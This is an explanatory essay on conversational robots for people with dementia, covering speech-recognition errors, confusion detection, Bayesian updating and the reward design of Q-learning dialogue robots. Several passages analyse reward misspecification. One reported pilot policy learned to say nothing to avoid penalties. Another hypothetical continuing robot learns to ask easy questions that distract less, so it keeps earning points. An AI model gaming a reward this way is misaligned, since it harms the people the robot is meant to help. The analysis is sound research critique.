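The woman says "Oh, it was" and stops to look for the name. Many voice systems treat a fixed stretch of silence, often a second or less, as the end of a turn. Such a system would pass on "Oh, it was" as her whole answer and start the robot's next remark while she is still searching. The interruption may make her lose her thread, and the robot would then detect confusion that it had caused.

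Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* that a fixed window for replies is known to cause interruptions for people who speak slowly. Some people in the Co-STAR study needed nearly three seconds to begin an answer. But if the robot waits longer, a neighbour may speak first, and some people will assume that the robot has broken and stop talking to it.

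The best window therefore differs between people, and probably between morning and late afternoon for the same person. Cohn and colleagues suggest adjusting it to the speaker and showing clearly when the system is listening. They also suggest a button to start a conversation, because two people with dementia in their data had so much trouble saying the wake word "Alexa" that the system recorded hardly any of their commands properly.

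### Turning the sound into words

Researchers measure transcription errors by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Cohn and colleagues analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading 29 short commands to Alexa over a video call. Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. The team ran the recordings through two sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's publicly available speech recogniser. The error rate averaged about 0.12 for people with normal cognition, 0.14 for those with mild impairment and 0.32 for those with dementia.

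The gap in errors was especially wide for commands such as turning on a light, but the three groups had similar error rates for reminders. Quieter speech and a less steady voice were associated with more errors. So was a smaller proportion of pauses, which is surprising because people with dementia usually pause more. Cohn and colleagues suspect the task explains this, since speakers had to say "Alexa" and then wait briefly, and people with dementia may have skipped the wait. The larger of the two models made fewer errors for everyone, with the greatest improvement for people with dementia.

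Reading aloud is about the easiest speech a recogniser will get from someone with dementia, because the speaker doesn't have to find the words. Cohn and colleagues also left out four people with severe impairment, some of whom could not read the full sentences. They call their figures a conservative estimate of the difficulty in real use, and the figures probably understate the difficulty in a care home by a lot.

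Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, compared how well software recognises reading and freer speech. They recorded 208 German speakers at nine memory clinics, including 66 with mild to moderate dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, and tested three openly available recognisers: the large version of Whisper, NVIDIA's Parakeet and the research model OWSM. The figures below are word error rates in per cent.

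| Task | Whisper, healthy speakers | Whisper, dementia | Parakeet, dementia | OWSM, dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 5.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| Describing a picture | 7.6 | 18.5 | 17.1 | 26.4 |
| Describing it again from memory | 8.4 | 16.9 | 21.5 | 28.8 |
| Naming animals for a minute | 13.9 | 18.9 | 24.2 | 38.8 |
| Naming drawn objects | 10.9 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 38.5 |
| Retelling the story from memory | 10.8 | 25.2 | 37.4 | 35.8 |

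Of these tasks, retelling a story is the closest to reminiscence, and the best recogniser got about one word in four wrong on it. Parakeet was slightly better than Whisper when people with dementia read aloud or described what was in front of them, but much worse when they retold the story, so a developer who tests only on reading could choose the wrong recogniser. The tests took place in quiet rooms, with people who had adequate hearing.

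Further training on dementia speech reduces Whisper's errors. In *WhisperD*, Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) retrained four sizes of the model on about eleven hours of such speech, mostly picture descriptions, along with sessions in which five people with dementia talked to a robot. On speakers who were not in the training data, the medium-sized version's error rate fell from 0.39 to 0.24. The small version's fell from 0.48 to 0.28, which matters for robots with limited computing power.

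Some of that gain probably comes from transcribing "uh" and "um". Standard Whisper leaves out nearly all of these sounds, while the retrained medium version transcribed 70% of them. They are worth keeping because they distinguish a person who is looking for a word from one who has finished. The test was also easier than a live conversation. The team had removed the interviewers' voices and long silences, and cut the recordings into sentences, so the recogniser didn't have to work out who was speaking or when they had stopped.

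Two of standard Whisper's faults are particularly awkward for a companion robot because they can make a sensible answer look like silence or nonsense. Whisper sometimes produced no text when someone spoke in a low voice, and it sometimes invented words when it couldn't make out what was said. Akinrintoyo and colleagues give the examples of "bureau", which it transcribed as "b-roll" and "do you roll?", and "uh distinct", which became "staked".

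People with dementia are often patient with a machine that mishears them. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, tested a prototype with five people with dementia, who enjoyed it despite frequent mishearing. Pou-Prom, Raimondo and Rudzicz (2020), in *A Conversational Robot for Older Adults with Alzheimer's Disease*, found more misunderstanding with a robot than with a human partner, but it did not seem to put people off. A learning robot has a further problem because it scores each turn on the transcript, including any errors, even when the person doesn't mind being misheard.

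### Judging relevance, mood and confusion

If the recogniser turns her answer into "Oh it was are frank of the boat", the next program has to decide whether that is relevant to a question about swimming. The simplest method looks for expected words, and "boat" might be among them. This can work despite many recognition errors. In the German corpus, Braun and colleagues scored the object-naming test automatically by matching Whisper's transcripts against a list of accepted names. The scores correlated at 0.92 with scores from human transcripts, although Whisper got 17.6% of the words wrong across all speakers. For naming animals, the correlation was 0.99.

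Unlike questions about a memory, however, these tests have known answers. Nobody will have put "Frank" on the word list unless the family mentioned him. If she had answered that the water was freezing and she hated every minute, a list made for a swimming lesson might miss that too. A language model handles unexpected answers much better, but it can also find meaning that isn't there in a garbled transcript or mistake a vague answer for a confused one.

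Software can estimate mood from words, voice or face, but voice may be unreliable in dementia. Cohn and colleagues found that people with dementia spoke more slowly, more quietly and at a lower pitch than people with normal cognition, and emotion-recognition software tends to associate these features with sadness. A program trained on younger actors' speech could therefore rate a contented person as sad in every session.

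Facial expressions can also be misread, because wrinkles and folds can make a neutral old face look sad or angry even to human observers. Software usually starts by locating landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and researchers have found that it does this less accurately for people with dementia than for healthy older people, even after retraining. Some people with dementia also show less emotion than they feel, especially if they have Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia. A team could ask a relative or regular carer to label a few recordings of the person, then check whether the software's labels match before letting them affect the reward.

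*Identifying and Avoiding Confusion in Dialogue with People with Alzheimer's Disease* (Chinaei, Currie and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed attempt to detect confusion from speech. It used recordings of people describing a drawing of a kitchen. Speech-language pathologists marked signs of trouble in the conversation using twelve categories, such as asking for a repeat ("Pardon?"), saying that one can't remember, and failing to take up what the other person said. Two pathologists agreed closely (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then trained a small neural network to find the marked utterances.

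On the recordings of people with dementia, the network correctly identified 75% of the utterances with trouble and 84% of those without. These figures overstate its performance for two reasons. The network worked from transcripts that people had typed, rather than a speech recogniser's output. Trouble was also rare, so the team added artificial examples made by blending real ones, and the description of the method suggests that some of these ended up in the test data.

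Even if the figures held up in a lounge, roughly two in three of the network's flags would be wrong. People with dementia showed trouble in about 10% of their turns in these recordings. In 1,000 turns, the network would catch about 77 of the 102 with trouble and wrongly flag about 143 of the rest.

Among the features behind those flags, the strongest sign of trouble was a high ratio of pronouns to nouns, as in "he put it over there". Many people with Alzheimer's disease talk like that even on a good day, because they lose nouns first. A speech recogniser can also create the pattern by missing nouns. If it drops "Frank" and "boat" from the woman's answer, the transcript reads "Oh, it was our, off the", which looks much more like trouble than what she said.

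### What silence can mean

If the microphone misses her entire answer, the robot detects several seconds of silence, just as it would if she hadn't spoken. If she didn't speak, she may be confused, may not have heard the question, may still be thinking, or may not want to talk about Frank because he drowned. She could also be enjoying the photograph and see no need to say anything.

The right response to silence depends on its cause. Repeating the question more loudly helps if the person didn't hear it, but interrupts her if she is thinking and pesters her if she has declined to answer. A simpler question helps if she is confused but may insult her if she isn't. If she is content, the robot doesn't need to respond. The reminiscence study by Yuan and colleagues puts all these cases in a single category, "no answer", so its policy can distinguish them only through its estimates of mood and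 confusion, and there is very little evidence for those estimates when nobody is speaking.

A study by Yoshii and colleagues gives little reason to think that a robot can identify confusion from the timing of speech alone. They recorded 94 older people, half of whom had mild cognitive impairment, chatting with the humanoid robot Pepper. Response times and silences differed significantly between the two groups, but the differences were below the usual threshold for even a small effect. A classifier using 16 features of speech told the groups apart with 68.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody in the study had dementia, in which pauses may be more informative, and the study compared different people rather than different moments in one person's speech.

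People also ignore robots. Rudzicz's team analysed the talk from the tea-making experiment, and Chinaei and colleagues report that over 40% of the signs of trouble that people with Alzheimer's disease showed with the robot were failures to take up what it had said. Coding this as trouble is reasonable when two people are talking, but someone watching a kettle may have understood the robot and decided to reply later.

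A robot can use other evidence to narrow down why a person hasn't answered. If she is leaning towards the photograph she was asked about, she is less likely to be refusing than if she has turned her chair away. If she misses questions from her left but not from her right, the trouble is probably her hearing. A good carer would also ask a simple question, such as "Shall I say that again?", and a nod would tell the carer more than another five seconds of listening. To get the same answer, a robot needs a camera to detect the nod or a button for her to press.

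### Updating a belief

None of these signals is reliable enough to act on alone, so the robot has to add them up. It can use Bayes' rule, the same calculation as for the four-second silence earlier, starting from a prior, which is the probability before the new evidence. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that the woman is confused before she speaks. A detector flags 70% of the turns in which a person is confused, and also flags 20% of the turns in which they aren't. If it flags this turn,

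$$P(\text{confused} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.21}{0.35} = 60\%$$

A second flag on the next turn starts from 60% instead of 30%:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.42}{0.50} = 84\%$$

It can be easier to think in odds. A flag is 3.5 times as likely when she is confused as when she isn't (0.7 divided by 0.2), so each flag multiplies the odds of confusion by 3.5. The odds start at 3 to 7. The first flag raises them to 10.5 to 7, which is the same 60%, and the second raises them to 36.75 to 7, which is the same 84%.

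The starting point matters as much as the detector. For someone with a 10% chance of being confused, one flag from the same detector gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.07}{0.25} = 28\%$$

She is still much more likely to be following than not, so a robot that explained everything again whenever it saw the flag would be wrong nearly three times in four.

It's hard to choose a prior for how often a person's speech will show signs of trouble. Chinaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which 23.6% of utterances in conversations with people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease involved some breakdown and repair, compared with 33% in the middle stage and 18% in conversations between people without the disease. In their own picture-description data, 10% of turns had signs of trouble. In the tea-making experiment, 81.9% of what people said to the robot had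 such signs, as did 93.3% of what they said to an unfamiliar human. The rate depends on the task, the partner and the coding scheme, so a prior taken from a published corpus could be off by a factor of eight. A team would do better to estimate it for each person, from a few sessions watched by someone who knows them.

The calculation also assumes that nothing changes between the two flags. Suppose the robot responds to the first flag by explaining, and that explanations clear up confusion half the time and never cause it. The chance that she is confused then falls from 60% to 30% before she speaks again, and a second flag only brings it back to 60%.

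### Why the second flag counts for less

The 84% also assumes that the detector's two errors are independent, like separate coin tosses, which they aren't when the speaker has a quiet voice. If the recogniser drops her nouns on one turn because she speaks softly, it will probably drop them on the next turn too, since her voice, the microphone and the noise from the television are the same.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the 20% rate of false alarms is an average over two kinds of speaker. Three-quarters of people speak clearly enough that the detector wrongly flags only 5% of their turns. The other quarter have voices that trigger false flags 65% of the time. The average is still 20%, and so a first flag still gives 60%, if nobody knows which kind of speaker the woman is. But the chance of two false flags in a row is now

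$$0.75 \times 0.05^2 + 0.25 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.108$$

when independent errors would make it 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the detector still catches 70% of confused turns independently for everybody, two flags give

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.49}{0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.108} \approx 66\%$$

After two flags, the true probability that she is confused is 66%, but a robot that treats the flags as independent would compute 84%. A third flag should raise the probability to about 68%, but the robot would compute 95%, mostly because she is quiet.

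Averages hide this problem. A developer could test the detector on a hundred people, find the specified 70% detection and 20% false alarm rates, and still have a robot that constantly misjudges a quarter of them. Those are likely to be the people with the softest voices, for whom the evidence on transcription is also the worst. If the robot's reward includes a penalty for confusion, the robot will also be wrongly penalized turn after turn when talking with them, and its policy may learn to ask them only easy questions.

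The remedy is to measure the detector's error rate for each person. Someone who knows the woman could sit in on a relaxed conversation in which she is clearly following, and count the flags. If the detector wrongly flags 65% of her turns, a flag should raise the probability only from 30% to 32%, and it would be sensible to stop using that detector for her. Cohn and colleagues propose a similar approach for transcription, in which the system would learn each speaker's voice from a few set phrases. Carers could correct doubtful transcripts later, if the person agrees to let them hear the recordings.

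### Acting on a belief: the COACH assistant

A robot can weigh each action by how likely the person is to be in each state, or it can pick the most likely state and treat it as fact. The reminiscence study uses the second approach, which is simpler. Its robot looks up one row in a table of 18 states and acts on it.

COACH helps people with dementia wash their hands. A camera follows the person at the sink, and the system gives a spoken or video prompt only when the person seems to need one. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (Grześ, Hoey and colleagues, 2018) describes how to build systems of this type. The hidden state has three parts: how far the task has got, what the person has just done, and what they can currently remember or recognise. In the paper's tea-making example, to open the box, the person must recall that it contains teabags and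 see that it is closed. A prompt makes the person more likely to regain the ability it addresses.

The designers tell the system how often each sensor misses things and how often it raises false alarms. They also attach a penalty to every prompt, because they want people to do as much as possible unaided. Together, these make the system cautious. If the camera briefly loses sight of someone's hands, such a system still assigns a high probability to soapy hands, because they were soapy a second ago. Since a needless prompt carries a penalty, it can wait and check again. A system that treated each camera reading as fact might tell the person to use the soap a second time, which could confuse somebody who was managing well.

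The difference also shows in conversation. In the earlier example, a four-second silence left a 46% chance that the woman was lost. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a hard question scores 3 points if she is following and loses 6 if she is lost, while an explanation scores 1 if she is lost and 0 if she isn't. A robot that acts on the most likely state assumes she is following and asks the hard question. But the question's expected score is 0.54 × 3 − 0.46 × 6, or about −1.1, while the explanation's is about 0.5. With these scores, the robot should explain whenever the chance that she is lost is above 30%. A robot that acts on the most likely state switches to explaining only at 50%, so between 30% and 50% it asks a hard question even though an explanation has a higher expected score.

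Chinaei and colleagues tested a belief-tracking policy in simulated conversations about a picture. The robot could ask about the picture, encourage or repeat, and it earned points when the person mentioned both halves of the picture without signs of trouble. The belief-tracking policy averaged 49 points. A comparison policy, which took the most likely state from the same belief and did what human interviewers had most often done in that state, averaged 30. This is weaker evidence for belief tracking than the scores suggest, because some of the gap may come from the comparison policy copying interviewers instead of planning ahead. The simulated people were also generated from the same probabilities that the belief-tracking policy had used for planning, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

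A policy that tracks a belief about the person's state can still fail if its reward is badly chosen. In a pilot that used free conversation instead of picture description, the researchers rewarded the policy only for avoiding signs of trouble, and it consistently chose to say nothing.

COACH's sensor errors are also easier to measure than a companion robot's errors about a person's state. A team can measure the tap sensor's error rates in an afternoon by checking its reports against whether the tap was actually running. They can't directly observe whether the woman was confused. The best available check is the opinion of somebody who knows her, and she may be able to give her own if they ask her straight away. A team that never collects those opinions will have to guess the error rates it puts into Bayes' rule, so its robot's estimate of 60% or 84% will look more precise than it is.

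## Rewarding answers: the robot that responds to repeated questions

A person with dementia who keeps asking what time the party starts can wear down even a patient carer, but a robot can give the same answer fifty times in the same tone of voice. *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* builds on this advantage with a robot that always answers the repeated question and can then ask one of its own. The robot's question is meant partly to draw the person away from the one they keep repeating and partly to get them talking and thinking. The robot uses Q-learning to learn how often to add such a question and how hard to make it.

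The designers gave the robot four rates for adding a follow-up question to its answers: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. At 0.1 it adds a question to one answer in ten, and at 1.0 it adds one every time. The questions also have three levels of difficulty. "Would you like some tea?" is easy because the person can answer yes or no. "What would you like to drink?" is moderately hard, and "What do you think about this tea?" is hard because the person has to form an opinion and put it into words. Combining the four rates with the three levels gives the robot twelve possible actions.

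The reward depends on how the person replies and how hard the question is (1 for easy, 2 for moderately hard, 3 for hard).

| What happens after the robot's answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The person gives a relevant answer to the follow-up question | 1, 2 or 3, equal to the difficulty |
| The person gives an irrelevant answer | 0.5 |
| The person doesn't answer | −0.2 × difficulty |
| The robot asks no follow-up question | 0 |

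Some of this design is well judged. If the robot asks about the tea and the person says that her mother had a blue coat, the robot still earns half a point, because the designers thought that such talk means something to her. The same answer would be marked wrong on a memory test. The robot loses more points if the person is silent after a hard question than after an easy one, so the reward takes account of the risk of asking too much. The robot also answers the person's own question whatever its policy, so it can't learn to withhold the time of the party to keep her talking.

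One of the four simulated people has no cognitive impairment, and the others have mild cognitive impairment, moderate dementia and severe dementia. Each comes in three versions, with high, medium or low engagement. A simulated person is a table of probabilities that gives the chances of a relevant answer, an irrelevant answer and no answer at each level of difficulty. The researchers chose these numbers to fit reasonable rules, for example that harder questions get fewer relevant answers and that less engaged people reply less often. They did not estimate the numbers from recordings of real people.

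### What the robot learned to ask

Since the tables give every probability, the expected score of each question takes one line of arithmetic. The simulated person with moderate dementia and high engagement gives a hard question a relevant answer 50% of the time, an irrelevant answer 23% of the time and no answer 27% of the time. The hard question's expected score is therefore

$$0.50 \times 3 + 0.23 \times 0.5 - 0.27 \times 0.6 \approx 1.45$$

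For a moderately hard question the chances are 63%, 22% and 15%, which gives 1.31. For an easy one they are 70%, 20% and 10%, which gives 0.78. The next table shows the same calculation for both people with dementia, alongside the policy the robot learned.

| Simulated person | Easy | Moderately hard | Hard | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate dementia, high engagement | 0.78 | 1.31 | 1.45 | Always follow up, hard or moderately hard |
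| Moderate dementia, medium engagement | 0.67 | 1.03 | 0.70 | Always follow up, moderately hard |
| Moderate dementia, low engagement | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.20 | Always follow up, easy |
| Severe dementia, high engagement | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.52 | Follow up one time in ten, easy |
| Severe dementia, medium engagement | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.56 | Follow up one time in ten, easy |
| Severe dementia, low engagement | −0.16 | −0.38 | −0.59 | Follow up one time in ten, easy |

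The robot asks easier questions as dementia gets worse and as engagement falls, which is what a carer would hope for. It asks the two people without dementia hard questions almost throughout.

The top row is more troubling because the hard question has the highest expected score, although it goes unanswered nearly three times as often as the easy one. The published policy lists hard and moderately hard questions as equally good for this person, probably because their scores are close and the learning is noisy. With a learning rate of 0.03, the robot's estimate of the hard question's score keeps fluctuating, typically about 0.2 above or below the true value. The two scores differ by only 0.14, so which question looks better depends on the last few replies.

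Either way, the easy question scores far lower. A man with moderate dementia who could answer "Would you like some tea?" nine times in ten, counting irrelevant answers, would often have no reply to "What do you think about this tea?" In the simulation, a silence lowers the robot's score by 0.6 points and the episode then ends. A real man may notice each time he can't answer.

This preference comes mostly from using the difficulty levels as point values. The designers wanted the robot to stimulate people's thinking as much as possible, and they cite earlier work on matching a challenge to a person's ability. That is a reasonable aim, but nothing in the study shows that giving an opinion about tea helps a person three times as much as answering yes. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the points. If a relevant answer to a hard question earned 2.7 points instead of 3, the moderately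 hard question would rank first.

Zedda, Manca and Paternò describe a related design with the same feature in *Towards Adaptation of Humanoid Robot Behaviour in Serious Game Scenarios*. They used Q-learning to choose how the robot Pepper should behave during a memory quiz about recipes. The reward rises by 5 points when the person looks at the robot or its tablet and falls by 5 when they look elsewhere. A broad smile adds 5 points, a slighter one adds 1, and not smiling loses 1. A right answer adds 15 points if the robot was energetic, 10 if it was neutral and 8 if it was in a steadier, encouraging mode, and a wrong answer loses the same amount. Someone who gets three in four answers right would therefore earn the robot an average of 7.5 points per answer in the energetic mode and 4 in the encouraging one, even if the robot's manner made no difference to the person's answers, gaze or smiles.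 The team has tried the robot on three adults aged between 28 and 45, so nobody knows how older people would respond to it.

### All or nothing

The robot in the repeated-question study never settled on a follow-up rate of 0.4 or 0.7 for anybody, because its expected reward was proportional to the rate. A robot that follows up 40% of the time, for example, earns 40% of the question's expected score. The best rate is therefore 1.0 if that score is positive and 0.1 if it is negative, and all the rates tie if it is exactly zero.

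The model treats each repeated question as a fresh start, so the fifteenth follow-up is worth exactly as much as the first. A person would probably experience them differently. One question about tea after the robot gives the time of the party is friendly, but a question after every one of fifteen answers might feel like an interview. Because the model doesn't account for this, the robot always follows up with the poorly engaged person who has moderate dementia, even though half of its easy questions get no reply.

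For the person with severe dementia, the robot goes to the other extreme. An easy question gets a relevant answer 4% of the time, an irrelevant one 8% of the time and silence the other 88%, even when engagement is high. The expected score is

$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 0.5 - 0.88 \times 0.2 \approx -0.10$$

Saying nothing more would earn a better score of 0, but the designers set the minimum rate for adding a question at 0.1. The robot therefore answers her question, adds one of its own at that rate, and otherwise stays quiet.

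This highly engaged woman is assumed to be paying attention to the robot already, but it learns to say almost nothing to her beyond the answer. She may like its voice, nod, or watch its hands move, but the robot would earn no points for any of that.

It isn't clear that a robot should keep asking questions of someone who answers about one in eight. Unanswered questions can irritate people, and a carer might well stop asking too. But the carer would probably then do something else, such as admire the person's cardigan, hum a tune or sit with them, whereas the robot can only ask or not ask.

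### One penalty, two people

An obvious repair is to change the penalty for silence. Call the coefficient *c*, which the designers set at 0.2. For the person with moderate dementia and high engagement, the expected scores become

$$\text{hard: } 1.615 - 0.81c \qquad \text{moderately hard: } 1.37 - 0.30c \qquad \text{easy: } 0.80 - 0.10c$$

Once *c* exceeds about 0.48, the robot switches from the hard question to the moderately hard one, which still goes unanswered 15% of the time. It would choose the easy question only if *c* exceeded 2.85, more than fourteen times its published value.

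For the person with severe dementia and high engagement, an easy question scores

$$0.08 - 0.88c$$

This is positive only when *c* is below about 0.09, so the robot will talk to this person only below that value. Getting it to spare the other person the hard questions requires a *c* above 0.48, which means no single value can do both.

Changing *c* a lot in either direction also harms other people in the study's tables. If *c* rises above 0.85, the robot almost stops following up with the poorly engaged person who has moderate dementia. A *c* below about 0.03 makes talking worthwhile even with the least engaged version of the person with severe dementia, but the robot then starts asking the same person with moderate dementia harder questions, and two-thirds of them go unanswered.

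The coefficient is meant to signal that a question was too hard, but it also ends up determining whether a person is worth talking to at all. Silence is useful evidence about the question when it comes from someone who usually replies, but if a person is silent 88% of the time after the easiest question available, her silence is mostly evidence about her illness.

A team could set a separate coefficient for each person, with help from a carer who knows them. It could also score each reply against what is usual for that person. Akalin and Loutfi describe two robots that were rewarded for change instead of level. One was a chess companion for children, whose reward was the change in the estimated chance of a good mood from before the robot offered support to after. The other was a storytelling robot, whose reward was the change in the listener's engagement. With a reward like this, a woman's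 usual silence would not lower the robot's score, and a rare word from her would raise it a lot. Neither robot was built for people with dementia, whose usual level can shift between morning and afternoon.

### Nothing to keep track of

The researchers first described their model as a POMDP, with a hidden state to infer. The 2022 journal version of *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* calls it a plain Markov decision process, which is closer to what they built. Each episode starts with the person asking a repeated question. The robot takes one action, the person replies or doesn't, and the episode ends. Every choice therefore starts from the same state, and the robot's table of estimates reduces to one row with twelve entries. The problem is about as simple as the shopping-mall robot's choice among six speaking styles.

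The journal version also gives the discount factor, 0.95, but it has no effect here because no later turn exists for it to discount.

Both versions claim that the robot can detect a change in engagement, the hidden variable, from the relevance of people's replies alone. The evidence is that the learned policy differs between the high-, medium- and low-engagement versions of each person. But those policies come from twelve separate training runs, and engagement stayed fixed throughout each one. The results show that the robot can learn a suitable policy for somebody whose engagement never changes, but not that it would notice a change. The researchers acknowledge that real people vary and that they left this variation out for simplicity.

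The study's own numbers allow a rough estimate of what would happen. Suppose the robot has learned its policy for the person with moderate dementia in the mornings, when he is highly engaged, and keeps learning at the same rate in the afternoon, when his engagement is low. In the afternoon, a hard question goes unanswered 82% of the time. Its value in the table falls a little after each silence, but the other values are also left over from the morning, and several are higher than the value of an easy question. On average, he would have to repeat his question about fifty times before the robot settled on asking an easy one.

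A robot that tracked a belief about his engagement would do much better. Suppose engagement is either high or low, and the robot starts the afternoon 80% sure that it is high. Suppose it also knows how often he answers in each state. A hard question is still the best choice, so the robot asks one and gets no reply. The chance of low engagement rises from 20% to 43%, which makes a moderately hard question the better choice. After two more silences the chance is 94%, and the robot changes to easy questions. It makes that change after three silences instead of about fifty repetitions, although the comparison is tilted in its favor because it would really have to learn those response rates from the man himself.

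The robot's policy settled within 30 rounds of 150 episodes each, or up to 4,500 repeated questions for each simulated person. Someone who repeated a question thirty times a day would need about five months to ask that many, and the robot would be choosing at random one time in ten throughout. The main advantage of Q-learning here is that it doesn't need a table of probabilities to begin with. A designer who had such a table could work out the whole policy with a pocket calculator, but nobody has one for a real resident. Some of the same researchers have since started on better data. *A Database of Multimodal Data to Construct a Simulated Dialogue Partner* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a first step, using Pepper to run a communication task with people who don't have dementia.

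The journal version adds a demonstration with Pepper in which a researcher played the person with dementia. The researcher asked what time the party was, and Pepper gave the time and then asked a follow-up question. The team had written the questions and answers in advance and coded the policy by hand, so the robot wasn't learning during the conversation. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out the policy, but not how a person with dementia would respond.

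The 2021 version also proposed involving carers or therapists in the learning process, to keep people safe and help the robot learn faster. The journal version leaves this out of its list of future work, which is a pity because a carer could tell the robot straight away that the man is tired this afternoon.

### If the conversation continued

The researchers drew a second version of their model, in which the conversation continues after the reply, but they sensibly started with the simplest case and trained only the one-step version. Letting the conversation continue with the same reward could create a new problem.

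The robot earns points only from follow-up questions, which it asks only after the person has repeated a question. One of its purposes is to distract the person from repeating the question, but it earns no points for doing so. If it succeeded in a continuing conversation, the robot would stop earning points.

Take a woman who gives the same replies as the highly engaged person with moderate dementia, so that a moderately hard question scores 1.31 on average and an easy one 0.78. Now add two invented numbers. After the moderately hard question, which gets her thinking about something else, she stops asking about the party half the time. After the easy one she says "yes, please" and stops asking only one time in ten. If *r* is the average score for a question and *q* is the chance that she stops, the return *G* from always asking that kind of question is

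$$G = r + 0.95\,(1 - q)\,G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G = \frac{r}{1 - 0.95\,(1 - q)}$$

For the moderately hard question, this gives 1.31 / 0.525, or about 2.5. For the easy question, it gives 0.78 / 0.145, or about 5.4. The robot would learn to ask the easy question because it distracts her less, so she asks about the party again.

The one-step version doesn't have this fault because every episode begins with a repeated question no matter what the robot did before, so the robot can't influence how often the person asks. Some continuing versions would avoid it too. With other numbers, the question that distracts best could also score best. A team could add points for each time the person stops asking, but in this example the bonus would have to be about 11 points to change the ranking, nearly four times the most that any single answer can earn.

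The same reward would also give a better answer a lower score. Many families write the time of an event on a whiteboard so that the person can check it themselves. If the robot left "Party at 7" on its tablet and she stopped asking, its score for the afternoon would fall.

Repeated questions are easier to measure than mood or confusion. Care home staff could count them for a week with the robot and a week without it. This would directly test whether the robot achieves its stated purpose, which its point total cannot do.

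### Judging a robot by the length of the conversation

An earlier robot did hold longer conversations. Magyar, Kobayashi and colleagues described it in the 2019 paper *Autonomous Robotic Dialogue System with Reinforcement Learning for Elderlies with Dementia*. Like the repeated-question robot, it used Q-learning, but with a different set of choices. According to *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia*, it could give a short response, such as a word of agreement or encouragement, give a longer one in the form of a question, or change the topic. It chose based on its previous action and an internal measure of motivation closely tied to the person's own. Zedda and colleagues add that the strategy took account of people's preferred topics and their emotions.

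These choices suit dementia better than a choice between asking a question and doing nothing. A short word of encouragement needs no reply, so the robot can offer it to people who rarely reply. Many carers also change the topic when a conversation starts to upset somebody. The robot's state includes its last action, so the policy can at least avoid asking two questions in a row, which a robot with only one state cannot do.

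The robot reportedly kept conversations with older people going for at least 20 minutes, a technical achievement for a machine working without a hidden operator in 2019. Longer conversation is also a common goal in this field. *The Effects of Physically Embodied Multiple Conversation Robots on the Elderly* (Nishio, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a pair of robots could give care-home residents the chance to talk for longer.

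Twenty minutes of conversation is weak evidence of benefit. A resident who has waited all day for company might enjoy the whole conversation, while another might stay because it seems rude to leave while somebody is asking her questions. A third might not know how to make the robot stop. Researchers would at least need to compare the length with something, such as how long the same people chat to a member of staff, and have some sign of whether they wanted to go on.

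Two of Magyar's co-authors also contributed to work on anxiety, an outcome closer to wellbeing. In *Anxiety Reduction Through Close Communication with Robotic Media*, Yamazaki, Kase and colleagues (2020) report that anxiety fell among people with dementia who used such devices, but caution that the effect may depend on the type of dementia, the person's personality and how far the dialogue is personalised. Their overview covers robotic media in general, so it can't show whether the learned policy helped. To test that, a team would have to measure anxiety with the learned policy and then with the same robot choosing its responses at random.

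## Penalising confusion and distress: the reminiscence robot

The robot that answers repeated questions earns points only from the person's replies, and a tearful reply counts as much as a cheerful one. The robot in *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows photographs and asks about them, and it loses points when it classifies the person as upset or confused. How well this protects the person depends on how large the loss is compared with the points the robot can earn from an answer.

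### Six choices and a fixed rule

After each turn, the robot assigns the person to one of the 18 states described earlier, based on her answer, her mood and whether she is confused. It then chooses among six actions: asking an easy, moderately hard or hard question, repeating the question, explaining it, or comforting her.

A seventh action follows a fixed rule. If she has been upset or confused for two turns in a row, the robot asks whether she wants to carry on, change to another photograph, or stop. In the simulation, carrying on leaves her state unchanged, a new photograph resets it to silent, neutral and not confused, and stopping ends the session. Otherwise the session ends after 50 turns or 15 photographs.

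The designers wanted the offer to give people a sense of control and relieve some of the stress of the therapy. It is probably the design's best feature, because the robot asks what the person wants instead of guessing, though it can still misjudge when to ask. The detector wrongly flagged 65% of turns by the soft-voiced speakers in the earlier example. At that rate, two consecutive turns would both be wrongly flagged 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), and the robot would keep interrupting people who were following well.

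Something similar happens in the one simulated session the paper prints. The simulated person is cheerful but silent and confused, so the robot repeats its question. The next answer is relevant and cheerful, but the program still marks the person as confused. This counts as a second bad turn, so the robot interrupts the conversation to make its offer, and the simulated person picks a new photograph. A human carer would probably have let the story continue.

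### Scoring a turn

The score for each turn is the sum of three parts, for mood, confusion and the answer. Yuan and colleagues tried two versions, which differ only in the points the robot gets for answers to hard questions.

| What the robot detects after its action | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, neutral or positive mood | −3, 1 or 2 | −3, 1 or 2 |
| Confused or not confused | −2.5 or 2 | −2.5 or 2 |
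| No answer | −2 | −2 |
| Irrelevant answer to a hard question | 1.75 | 3 |
| Irrelevant answer to a moderately hard question | 0.75 | 0.75 |
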